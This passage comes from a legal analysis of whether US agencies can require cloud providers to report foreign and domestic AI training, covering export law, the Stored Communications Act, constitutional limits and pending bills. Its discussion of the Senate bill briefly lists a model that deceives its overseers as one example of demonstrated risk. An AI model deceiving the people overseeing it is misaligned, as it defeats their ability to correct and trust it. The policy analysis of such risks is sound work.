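A provider would reply that Commerce was building a permanent system for watching AI developers, which Congress must clearly authorize under the major questions doctrine. The strength of this argument depends largely on what Commerce wrote when it issued the rule. Under the APA, judges normally uphold an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. If officials had justified the reports as a way to find dangerous models, government lawyers could not switch to an industrial capacity rationale once the lawsuit began. The rule would have a good chance of surviving if Commerce had justified it on industrial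 capacity grounds, but relying on model safety would put it in real danger.

#### The remote-user rule

The government's best argument is that the challenger cannot meet the test for review. BIS may require information needed to carry out ECRA, the *Esquel* court read the catch-all provision broadly, and no provision clearly forbids requiring reports on the people who use a controlled chip. The reports would also help BIS check whether companies are obeying the license requirement in its November rule.

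The challenger's best argument concerns chips that never leave the United States, such as those a company in Shanghai rents in Virginia. A report on that rental cannot be "necessary to carry out" an act about exports if the rental is not an export. This argument would probably succeed under ordinary APA review. It could easily fail under *ultra vires* review, because a judge might think BIS had misread the act and still find that it had violated no clear prohibition. For chips in Malaysia that the operator holds under an American license, the challenger has a weak case even on the merits.

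A provider that lost this case could refuse to report and argue about the statute if the government prosecuted it, but few executives would risk prison to get a fuller hearing. The provider could also bring a constitutional claim, which the APA exemption does not bar. FedEx brought one alongside its *ultra vires* claim, and the trial judge rejected it on the merits.

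## Privacy, search and speech limits on reports about customers

Even if a cloud provider lost every argument about IEEPA, the DPA and ECRA, it could still have good grounds for refusing to report on its customers. A federal privacy law restricts what the provider may tell the government, and the Constitution limits searches and compelled speech. How much these limits matter depends on what officials ask for. A usage report would give a customer's name and chip-hours, while a model report would describe the model the customer is training and the data it is using.

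### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act (SCA) in 1986 to protect information that people leave with communications and computing companies. One kind of business it covers is a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines as providing computer storage or processing services to the public over an electronic communications system. *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) points out that Commerce's 2024 proposal defined cloud infrastructure in very similar words. Salgado used to direct law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt was general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

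Section 2702, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, forbids these providers to disclose the contents of customers' communications. It also forbids them to give the government other information "pertaining to" a customer, which plainly includes a usage report. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* relied on that phrase when it objected to the 2024 proposal.

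The Stored Communications Act (SCA) protects customers of any nationality. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied it to an Indian citizen's emails stored on Microsoft's servers in the United States. A company in Shanghai that rents chips in Virginia could therefore rely on it too.

Several of the reports discussed earlier fall outside the SCA because they do not disclose a customer's records. A provider that reports the size of its own data center does not disclose who rents it, and a developer that reports its own training run is disclosing its own activity. The Defense Production Act proposal of September 2024 mainly called for such reports. A manufacturer that tells BIS where it shipped servers is not providing a computing service. A company that built a data center for a single laboratory could argue that it does not serve "the public", but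 Amazon and Microsoft could not make that argument about their cloud businesses.

### The routes for disclosing records

Providers may disclose customer records under the exceptions in section 2702 or the procedures in section 2703 (U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*).

| Route | What it requires | Could it support a standing usage report? |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Probable cause, found by a judge | No, because training a model is not a crime |
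| Court order | Specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation | No, for the same reason |
| Subpoena | A grand jury, a trial or a statute authorizing administrative subpoenas | Partly, but only for a list of basic records |
| Consent | The customer's agreement to the disclosure | Possibly |
| Telemarketing request | A fraud investigation of a customer engaged in telemarketing | No |
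| Emergency | A good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | Only in rare cases |

A presidential declaration under IEEPA does not satisfy the emergency exception. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) argues that serving foreign customers does not create the imminent danger the exception requires. The digital rights group adds that the government can use national security letters to seek customer information for investigations of terrorism or foreign spying. But those letters also depend on an investigation, whereas a standing rule would require reports on customers not suspected of anything.

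#### Subpoenas

An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without going to a judge first. Under the SCA, it can use one to get a customer's name, address, session times and durations, start date, types of service, network addresses, and means of payment. The list does not include chip-hours. The government could argue that session durations cover the hours and "types of service utilized" covers the chips. A provider could answer that Congress included how a customer pays but left out how much it buys. If the provider is right, Commerce could learn that a company in Seoul had opened an account for AI servers on April 1, but not whether it had rented eight chips or 33,000.

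Commerce might avoid the problem by asking for the name of every customer with more than 10,000 H100s. The answer would contain only names, but Commerce would also learn something about each named customer's usage. A court might see this as an attempt to get unlisted information indirectly.

A subpoena also differs from a reporting rule. Officials address a subpoena to a particular company, which can refuse and make them ask a court to enforce it. A reporting rule would apply automatically to future customers. Section 705 of the DPA lists regulations and subpoenas separately, which suggests that Congress treated them as different.

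Commerce could instead subpoena each large provider every quarter. This would be clumsy, but it would fit the SCA much better than a rule does. It would also work better under the DPA or ECRA, which both mention subpoenas, than under IEEPA. IEEPA's reporting clause refers to reports and the production of records but does not mention subpoenas, although Treasury issues what it calls administrative subpoenas under that clause.

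#### Consent

Commerce could require providers to include a contract clause in which anyone renting more than a certain number of chips consents to the provider reporting the rental. The SCA expressly allows disclosure with consent. But if every American provider had to use the clause, customers could refuse only by renting abroad or doing without the chips. A court could reasonably conclude that Commerce had used the consent exception to remove the SCA's protection altogether.

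The argument that a customer consented is stronger for export license applications. A Chinese company that wants to use 5,000 chips in Malaysia knows that the operator needs BIS's permission, and can decide whether it wants the chips enough to be named in the application. It can also agree in advance to any usage reports that the license requires.

The same approach would help with a model report, because providers do not ordinarily have the information it would require. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), technology trade groups told Commerce that the AI rule was impractical to implement because providers do not readily have the information it sought. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their models. A customer who signed a certification knowing that the provider would forward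 it to Commerce would have consented to that disclosure.

If a provider instead opened the customer's files to find out, the SCA's stricter rules on contents would apply. The government needs a warrant to obtain contents from a remote computing service without telling the customer. If the customer is notified, the statute also allows a subpoena or court order, but since a 2010 appeals court ruling on stored email, investigators have generally had to get a warrant. These rules cover data that a customer sends for processing and anything "created by means of computer processing" of that data, a phrase from 1986 that describes model weights fairly well.

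### Whether another statute overrides the SCA

According to Salgado and Litt, neither Commerce's 2024 proposal nor its explanation mentioned the SCA. They argued that the rule appeared to conflict with the SCA and that IEEPA does not override that statute. Courts usually favor a later, specific statute over an earlier, general one, and IEEPA, which dates from 1977, is the older and more general of the two. Congress could have added an exception to the SCA for national emergencies but did not.

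Many commenters agreed. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, called the rule inconsistent with the SCA. BSA, another software group, asked Commerce to revise the AI reporting requirement to avoid a violation. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked Commerce to drop the requirement or limit it to companies the SCA does not cover, but did not think a duty merely to keep records would violate the act.

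The government could make two arguments from the statutes' text, but both are weak. IEEPA protects people from liability for good-faith compliance, and the SCA bars lawsuits against providers that disclose information under a "statutory authorization". Both provisions protect the company that files the report, not the agency that demands it, and the SCA's protection refers to authorizations "under this chapter", meaning the SCA.

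Congress has also written the kind of exception Commerce needs into another law. A 1978 law restricts the government's access to bank records, but banks cannot use it to withhold information that another federal statute or rule requires them to report. The SCA has no similar clause, though it does have an exception for the CyberTipline, through which online companies report apparent sexual exploitation of children. Congress imposed that reporting duty by statute and updated its triggers in the CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's definition of the companies that must report includes remote computing services.

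The DPA is even older than IEEPA. Congress has renewed it many times since 1986, but extending a general power to collect information does not clearly repeal a specific privacy rule. ECRA is a harder case because it dates from 2018. The government could argue that Congress meant to include cloud providers when it let BIS require information from "any person" subject to the act. But courts are reluctant to find that a new statute implicitly repeals an old one, and ECRA's catch-all power covers only actions that other laws do not prohibit.

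A provider challenging a reporting rule under ECRA could therefore argue that BIS had violated a specific prohibition, the SCA's statutory ban on disclosing the records. The Xinjiang textile company had no such prohibition to cite in its case against Commerce. Even though judges review BIS's actions leniently, the SCA argument is stronger than the argument that computing time is not an export.

A standing rule requiring American cloud providers to report customers' names and chip-hours would probably violate the Stored Communications Act (SCA) as currently written, unless the customers had consented.

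### Searches of a customer's records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. A customer who objected to a report on this ground would first have to show that the government had searched something in which the customer had a protected interest. This has been difficult for ordinary business records since *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by the bank. The Court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it to the government. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

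The Court has since limited the doctrine twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records from a wireless carrier. It reasoned that such records reveal far more than bank slips and that people cannot realistically avoid creating them.

The more recent case is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones near the scene. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

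The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Six justices concluded that there had been a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them that the length of time does not matter, and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services. She compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even though Google stores them. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

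*Chatrie* gives little protection to records of chip-hours. A provider keeps these records to calculate a bill, as a bank records deposits, and they don't show where anyone lives or worships. Kagan also repeated *Carpenter*'s distinction between location data and bank records, so *Miller* still stands. Training data and model weights are more like the documents she described. If the government made a provider open those files to prepare a model report, a customer would have a good argument that this was a search. The government could answer that Kagan's reasoning protects individuals' private lives and does not cover industrial computing.

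Justice Gorsuch would have reached the same result as Kagan through property law. He noted that Google's contract called the records "your" information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete them. A cloud customer has similar control over its files, but not over the provider's invoices. Justice Alito, in dissent, distinguished taking a file from asking about facts recorded in it. He thought police could ask a proofreader whether a criminal's unpublished memoir placed the criminal at the scene of a robbery. On that view, a provider could describe a model without any search of the customer's property, but no other justice joined that part of his opinion.

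Lower courts may continue to read customers' rights narrowly. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that before *Chatrie* the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. But an analysis in the National Law Review suggests the third-party doctrine may continue to erode, as Gorsuch would like.

A foreign customer may also be unable to rely on the Fourth Amendment. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from an American search, partly because he lacked a substantial connection to the United States. A company in Shanghai could argue that renting 10,000 chips in Virginia creates such a connection, but it would be safer relying on the Stored Communications Act.

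### The provider's own rights

The provider can object too, because the report comes from its records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. Hotel owners who refused could be arrested on the spot, and the Court held that they must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing a penalty.

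A 2018 New York City ordinance was closer to a regular reporting requirement for cloud providers. To monitor short-term rentals, it required Airbnb and similar companies to submit monthly data about their hosts and rentals. In *Airbnb v. New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect, finding that demanding so much customer data, whether or not there was any suspicion of wrongdoing, was probably unconstitutional.

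The government would rely on *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed Treasury to require banks to report domestic cash transactions above a set amount, including the name, address and occupation of the person involved. The Court accepted that banks had to collect information simply because the government wanted it. But the information was limited, and Congress had a reasonable basis for thinking that people misused such transactions.

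A usage report with a high threshold looks more like the bank report than New York's rental ordinance. Only a few customers rent 32,500 H100s, and the provider would report three or four facts about each. If Commerce lowered the threshold to 33 chips, the rule would begin to resemble the ordinance.

#### The Corporate Transparency Act

The closest recent test of mass reporting is the Eleventh Circuit's *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025). The Corporate Transparency Act requires many companies to identify their beneficial owners to Treasury, and its definition of a beneficial owner is much like the one in the 2024 cloud proposal. The companies must give each owner's name, date of birth, address and identification document, and update the report within 30 days of a change. An association of small businesses argued that this requirement was a search without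 suspicion for general law enforcement purposes.

A district judge had struck down the act, holding that Congress had no power to pass it. In December 2025 the appeals court reversed that ruling and also rejected the Fourth Amendment argument, relying on *Shultz*. The court found the duty "uniform and limited" because every covered company had to supply the same short list of facts and officials had no discretion over whom to ask. It also mentioned the act's privacy safeguards: only certain agencies can request the data, Treasury must protect it, and the Comptroller General audits how Treasury uses it.

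The ruling is a limited precedent for cloud reports. The association had challenged the whole act, which is much harder than challenging how it applies to one company. By then Treasury had also exempted domestic companies. Treasury expected to collect information from only about 12,000 foreign entities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*.

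A usage report would probably hold up under the court's reasoning if Commerce used a fixed threshold and a short form. The open-ended questions in the 2024 DPA proposal would be much less likely to hold up, because officials would decide whom and what to ask. Commerce could reduce the legal risk by letting companies challenge a demand for information in court before facing any penalty.

Congress decided that anonymous companies and large cash transactions were dangerous enough to justify reports. For cloud customers, the President or the Commerce Department would make that judgment under an older, general statute. *Shultz* referred to a "congressional determination", so a provider could argue that an agency's conclusion deserves less weight. The argument would be strongest against a duty to report every American customer, because Congress has never identified ordinary AI training as wrongdoing.

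### Compelled speech

A reporting duty requires a provider to tell the government something, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned that the cloud proposal threatened free speech online. That concern applies more to the identity checks than to the training report. A dissident who runs a website from a rented server may need anonymity, and would have to prove citizenship to avoid the rules on foreign customers. The training report is unlikely to affect such a person, because very few dissidents rent computing power on the scale of 30,000 AI chips.

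Courts generally allow the government to require businesses to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to add that clients who lost might still owe court costs. The Court set a lenient test for requiring a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services. Such a requirement must reasonably relate to the state's interest in preventing deception and must not be unduly burdensome.

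*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that leniency. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notices concerned the state's services and abortion is a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports would probably force the companies to take positions on contested political questions.

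A usage report raises neither problem. A chip count is a fact about the provider's own business, and reporting it does not imply that the customer has done anything wrong. The provider also reports only to the government. In 1995 the Eighth Circuit ruled that a lawyer had to give the tax authorities the names of clients who had paid in large amounts of cash, and it stressed that he did not have to broadcast a message he disagreed with. A cloud provider reporting a customer is in a similar position, although the lawyer's clients had a stronger claim to confidentiality.

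A reporting rule can be unconstitutional even if the reports are kept confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately disclose their major donors to the state. The state collected far more information than it used, and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential forms online. The Court was protecting people's freedom to associate with a cause, which an ordinary chip rental does not involve. But a donor-funded nonprofit laboratory could raise a similar objection if a report had to identify who was paying for its training run.

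A model report is riskier because it can call for opinions. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider deciding whether to file would have had to judge whether a model could help spread disinformation, one of the dangers the proposal listed, and that judgment is partly political. Commerce could avoid most of the problem by asking only for factual measurements, such as the number of weights in a model and the size of its training data.

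### Trade secrets and foreign law

A usage report could reveal to a competitor how much a laboratory was spending and roughly when its next model would finish training, and a model report could reveal the design itself. This sensitivity does not make the demand illegal. The government usually collects such information and keeps it secret. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and both the DPA and ECRA contain confidentiality provisions. IEEPA has no comparable general provision, so a rule based on it ought to include one. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's trade secrets confidential and then discloses or uses them.

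Foreign data laws are harder for Commerce to deal with because it cannot change them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, so a report that gave only a company's name and chip-hours would seldom cause a serious problem. But the 2024 form would also have included email addresses, IP addresses and owners' names. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that keeping such data for two years after an account closed would conflict with the GDPR's requirement to minimize personal data.

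The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data in response to demands from foreign authorities. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* applies to data a provider controls anywhere in the world, so a provider cannot avoid an SCA demand by storing the records in Frankfurt. The SCA lets a provider ask a court to cancel or modify a demand that conflicts with certain countries' laws, but only if the demand is for the contents of communications. A provider contesting a demand for a European customer's name and payment details would have to rely on judges' general practice of weighing foreign law. If the American judge still ordered disclosure, the provider could be fined in Europe.

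## New legislation and voluntary arrangements

Congress could remove most of the legal obstacles to a reporting duty with a short statute that brings rented computing power under the export-control statute, adds an exception to the Stored Communications Act (SCA), and requires reports on American customers as well as foreign ones. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would do only the first of these. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins.

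### What the House passed

H.R. 2683 would add "remote access" to the activities the President may control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to access an item under American jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition also requires a state of mind and a finding of risk.

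The access must take place on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This phrase seems to describe the foreign customer, in which case it excludes almost nothing, because a company that logs in to a cluster it has rented always does so on purpose. If a court applied the phrase to the provider instead, BIS would have to show at least negligence, such as renting 5,000 chips to a new company without asking who owned it. That would be slightly more lenient than the strict liability that the D.C. Circuit allowed in the FedEx case. The bill would keep ECRA's willfulness requirement for crimes.

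The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The word "could" makes this test easy to meet. The Secretary could probably make one finding for all advanced AI chips, and judges would be reluctant to second-guess it.

The House bill would apply to foreign persons from every country. During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said that the definition covered only people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. His description fits the Senate's bill, but the House text contained no such limit, and a court would follow the text. BIS could therefore use the House version to control the Seoul developer's training run in Virginia. Latham & Watkins explains that BIS would probably read the bill to cover everything subject to the export rules, which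 includes all items in the United States and all American-made items abroad.

### How the Senate bill differs

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only items on the Commerce Control List, such as advanced AI chips. It applies only if the customer is a "foreign person of concern" and is outside the United States when it connects. The term means the government of one of the four countries Baumgartner named, a person subject to that government's jurisdiction, or a company that is located or headquartered in one of those countries or has its ultimate parent there.

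The required finding of risk is also stricter. The Secretary must determine that the use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, for example by training a model that makes biological weapons much easier to acquire, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities automatically, or deceives the people overseeing it. A provider could argue that this wording requires evidence from a past case, which would make it poorly suited to early warning. BIS could reply that a single past case is enough to demonstrate the risk for a whole class of chips.

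The two versions would treat the report's earlier examples differently, assuming that the Secretary has made the necessary finding:

| Customer | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai company using chips in Virginia | Covered | Covered |
| A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company using chips in Malaysia | Covered | Covered |
| A Seoul company using chips in Virginia | Covered | Ordinarily not covered |
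| A Delaware subsidiary of a Shanghai company, with staff who connect from California | Probably not covered, because it is an American company | Not covered, because the staff are in the United States |
| An American start-up using chips in Virginia | Not covered | Not covered |

#### The definition of cloud infrastructure

The Senate bill covers only access through "infrastructure as a service", as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it. It leaves out NIST's other two types of cloud service. With platform as a service, the customer supplies its own programs but the provider manages the underlying system. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application that the provider runs.

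The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this definition is too narrow. A Chinese laboratory that rents bare chips would need a license if BIS required one, but it could train the same model on a managed platform without one. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the definition, including services for training and fine-tuning models, while still limiting the bill to listed items.

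This criticism is persuasive, particularly for reporting. The provider of a managed platform typically starts and schedules the training job, so it knows more about the job than a company that only rents out machines. The Senate definition would leave out the services whose providers could report the most.

The House bill has the opposite problem. It covers any network connection, which appears to include software as a service. IAPS notes that this could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. With that authority, BIS would have had a much firmer basis for the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. IAPS does not think this is a reason to exclude software, but it urges Congress to limit the authority carefully if it grants it.

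### Whether the bills would authorize reports

Both versions would give BIS authority that it would have to exercise by writing rules. Neither would itself require a cloud provider to report anything or obtain a license. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and three cosigners told senators in a letter that the legislation would impose no new controls. The text supports that account over the one in Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026), which describes the House bill as prohibiting remote access without a license.

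The new authority mainly covers licenses, and BIS could attach reporting conditions to them, as it already does for chips. BIS could probably also require reports without a license. ECRA lets the Secretary demand information needed to carry out the act, which would come to include regulating remote access. Both bills also add remote access to a provision on monitoring shipments and other transfers. Another part of the same section already lets BIS ask for advance notice of an export in place of a license, and BIS could plausibly do the same for a rental. A rule requiring 15 days' notice before a Chinese customer began a large training run would be much easier to defend under either bill than it is today.

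That rule would apply only to foreign customers, and the SCA, which neither bill mentions, would still apply. Without the customers' consent, the government would have to argue that Congress had implicitly overridden that privacy law. This argument would be stronger than the one under IEEPA, since Congress would have acted recently and with cloud providers in mind, but writing the exception into the bill would be safer.

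The Senate version would also limit BIS's authority over remote access to ten years from enactment, while the House version has no end date.

### What the November rule changed

The strongest practical argument for the legislation used to be that Chinese companies could remotely use advanced chips in overseas data centers. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signers cited a report that Tencent, a Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's best chips, had secured the use of 15,000 of them through a Japanese provider. IAPS estimates that remote access could increase China's supply of advanced AI computing by at least 60% in 2026.

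The rule BIS issued in November 2026 covers much of this without new legislation. Even if Tencent's chips were no more powerful than H100s, 15,000 of them would be almost 20 times the rule's threshold. A supplier that knew about such an arrangement would now need a license to send the chips to the data center. Supporters of the bill can therefore no longer argue that Chinese companies are free to rent abroad any chips they cannot buy.

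The case for the bill is now strongest for data centers inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. Either version would let BIS directly regulate a Shanghai company's use of chips in Virginia, without having to find a shipment or transfer. The bill would also help with overseas operators that already have their chips and do not plan to buy more, because BIS could control the service instead of threatening to withhold future hardware. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to abandon than BIS's interim rule.

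### The arguments in Congress

Supporters mostly argue that if a Chinese company may not buy a chip because of how it could use it, the company should not be allowed to use one the same way over the internet. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) adds that closing this gap requires cloud providers to check who their customers are. The bills do not require such checks, but BIS could once it had authority over cloud rentals.

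The most detailed criticism of the Senate bill comes from Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud provider Oracle. *How we win* (Glueck, 2026) argues that the bill would shut American providers out of 30 to 45% of the world market and hand those customers to Huawei. The technology trade association ITI (2025) had made a milder argument, warning that restricting access to American cloud computing could undermine the goal of getting other countries to adopt American AI.

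The Senate bill is narrower than the ban on all cloud services for all Chinese customers that Glueck describes. It covers infrastructure services that use listed items, requires a finding of risk, and leaves BIS to decide whether anyone needs a license. The Huawei argument is also weaker for large AI clusters than for ordinary cloud services, because Chinese companies are short of chips. The February letter quotes a Tencent executive calling limited computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI.

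The text supports some of his objections. A Chinese engineer employed by a German company is arguably a "person subject to the jurisdiction" of China, so BIS could regulate the engineer's use of the company's cloud account even if the company has no other link to China. Glueck also points out that a customer with a Chinese parent would face controls in Singapore but not in Ashburn, Virginia, because the controls apply only to customers who connect from abroad. Congress could fix both problems with better definitions. It could also partly answer the commercial objection by telling BIS to require reports from providers instead of licenses for low-risk customers, since reporting does not make the customer wait for permission.

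#### Whether asking for the power concedes that BIS lacks it

When he introduced the Senate bill, McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors use American chips to train AI models (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). A company challenging the November rule would quote him. Other supporters have chosen their words more carefully. Representative Gabe Amo told the House that existing laws do not "explicitly" cover remote access, and IAPS writes that the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority.

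McCormick's remark should carry little weight in court. It is one senator's 2025 opinion of a statute that Congress passed in 2018, and the D.C. Circuit refused to draw a similar inference from a pending bill in the Xinjiang textile company's case. He was also talking about licenses for remote access, whereas the November rule requires a license for the chips. BIS's own cloud opinions, issued long before anyone proposed the bill, are a more damaging concession.

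Passing the bill could also cast doubt on the authority BIS already has. An operator accused of illegally serving a Chinese customer before the new law could argue that Congress would not have needed to act if BIS already had authority over remote access. The ten-year limit in the Senate version might also raise doubts about that authority after the limit expires, even where BIS relies on its older powers over chips. Congress could prevent both arguments by stating in the bill that it does not affect BIS's existing authority, but neither version includes such a statement.

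#### Where the bill stands

By June 2026 the House bill had not moved past the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate version went to the same committee. On December 3 the committee's chair, Tim Scott, endorsed a group of bills on chip sales to China that its members wanted to add to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, does not name the bills.

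The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. None of the nine divisions in the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is devoted to export controls, so any provision on remote access would have to be in a broader division, such as "Other Matters". The Remote Access Security Act was not yet law on December 8. If it does not pass by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

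### Bills on reporting by cloud providers

Two proposals from Representative Josh Gottheimer address reporting more directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (H.R. 9546, June 2026) would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers linked to American adversaries are misusing their services. Gottheimer's office states in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) that existing law creates a legal risk for companies that want to report such customers.

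The bill would remove that SCA risk, but it would permit providers to report, not require them to. A provider that wants to keep a profitable customer could stay silent, and one that sees nothing suspicious would have nothing to report. John Moolenaar, the bill's other sponsor, said it would "require" providers to verify their users' identities, which does not match the press release's own description of voluntary reports.

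Gottheimer's earlier draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated January 11, would direct the Commerce Department to require American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. If an entity associated with certain foreign entities used a provider's service, the provider would have to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules.

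The draft's title refers to training AI models, but its reporting duty does not depend on training and has no computing threshold. A provider would have to report a company that rented one server for a website, and its report on a company that rented 30,000 chips would not have to mention the chips. Adding a threshold and requiring providers to report chip-hours would produce fewer, more useful reports. The draft also does not address the SCA, although an express command from Congress to disclose customers' identities would be more likely than an agency rule to override that law.

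### Proposals that reach American training runs

California's SB 1047 was the best-known attempt to make cloud providers keep track of domestic customers. The state bill would have placed duties on both AI developers and on the operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years, give them to the state attorney general on request and be able to shut down the customer's training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it focused on the largest models instead of on how people used them.

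The cluster provision applied to customers of any nationality, but it only required operators to keep records and produce them when asked, so officials would not automatically have learned of a training run. It used the same cluster size as Executive Order 14110, so it too would have missed a run of 10^26 operations on a smaller cluster. The SCA also protects records from state governments, so the attorney general might have needed a subpoena, and even that might not have covered everything in the file. California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, puts its reporting duties on developers and has no equivalent cluster provision.

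Federal proposals have also concentrated on developers. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2026, comments on a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the center's staffing would limit how effective the requirement could be.

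Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have more power over AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI was moving far faster than legislation. He called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework also includes security requirements, civil penalties for false statements and authority to block risky models.

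In November 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. All of these duties would fall on the developer.

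Putting the duty on developers makes sense for safety tests and plans, which cloud providers do not have. It works less well for enforcing a waiting period or an order to stop training, because the government would be relying on the company it was trying to restrain. A cloud provider can see whether 30,000 chips are still in use, so Congress could require each covered developer to let its provider confirm the size and dates of its training runs. This would give the government an independent check and supply the consent that the SCA requires. If a developer owns its data centers, officials or outside evaluators would have to inspect its records instead.

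### Conditions in government contracts

The government can obtain some reports without new legislation by making them a condition of its contracts. Defense contracts already require companies to report cyber incidents affecting military information within 72 hours. An agency could require its cloud suppliers to report the size and location of their AI clusters and how much capacity they could make available in an emergency. A supplier that knowingly gave false information to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

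Requiring a supplier to report on its other customers would be harder. The federal procurement statute lets the President set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. In 2022 and 2023, several appeals courts kept President Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' employees on hold because they doubted that it fit this purpose, although the Ninth Circuit disagreed. A supplier could raise the same objection to a clause requiring it to report on a start-up that has no connection to the government's contract. The clause would be easier to justify if the information affected the service the agency was buying, such as whether other customers had already reserved the spare chips.

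A contract between the Pentagon and Amazon cannot waive the privacy rights of Amazon's other customers. Amazon would have to obtain their consent in its own terms of service. A reporting clause in government contracts would not affect providers that do not sell to the government, and a developer that disliked the clause could move to one of them.

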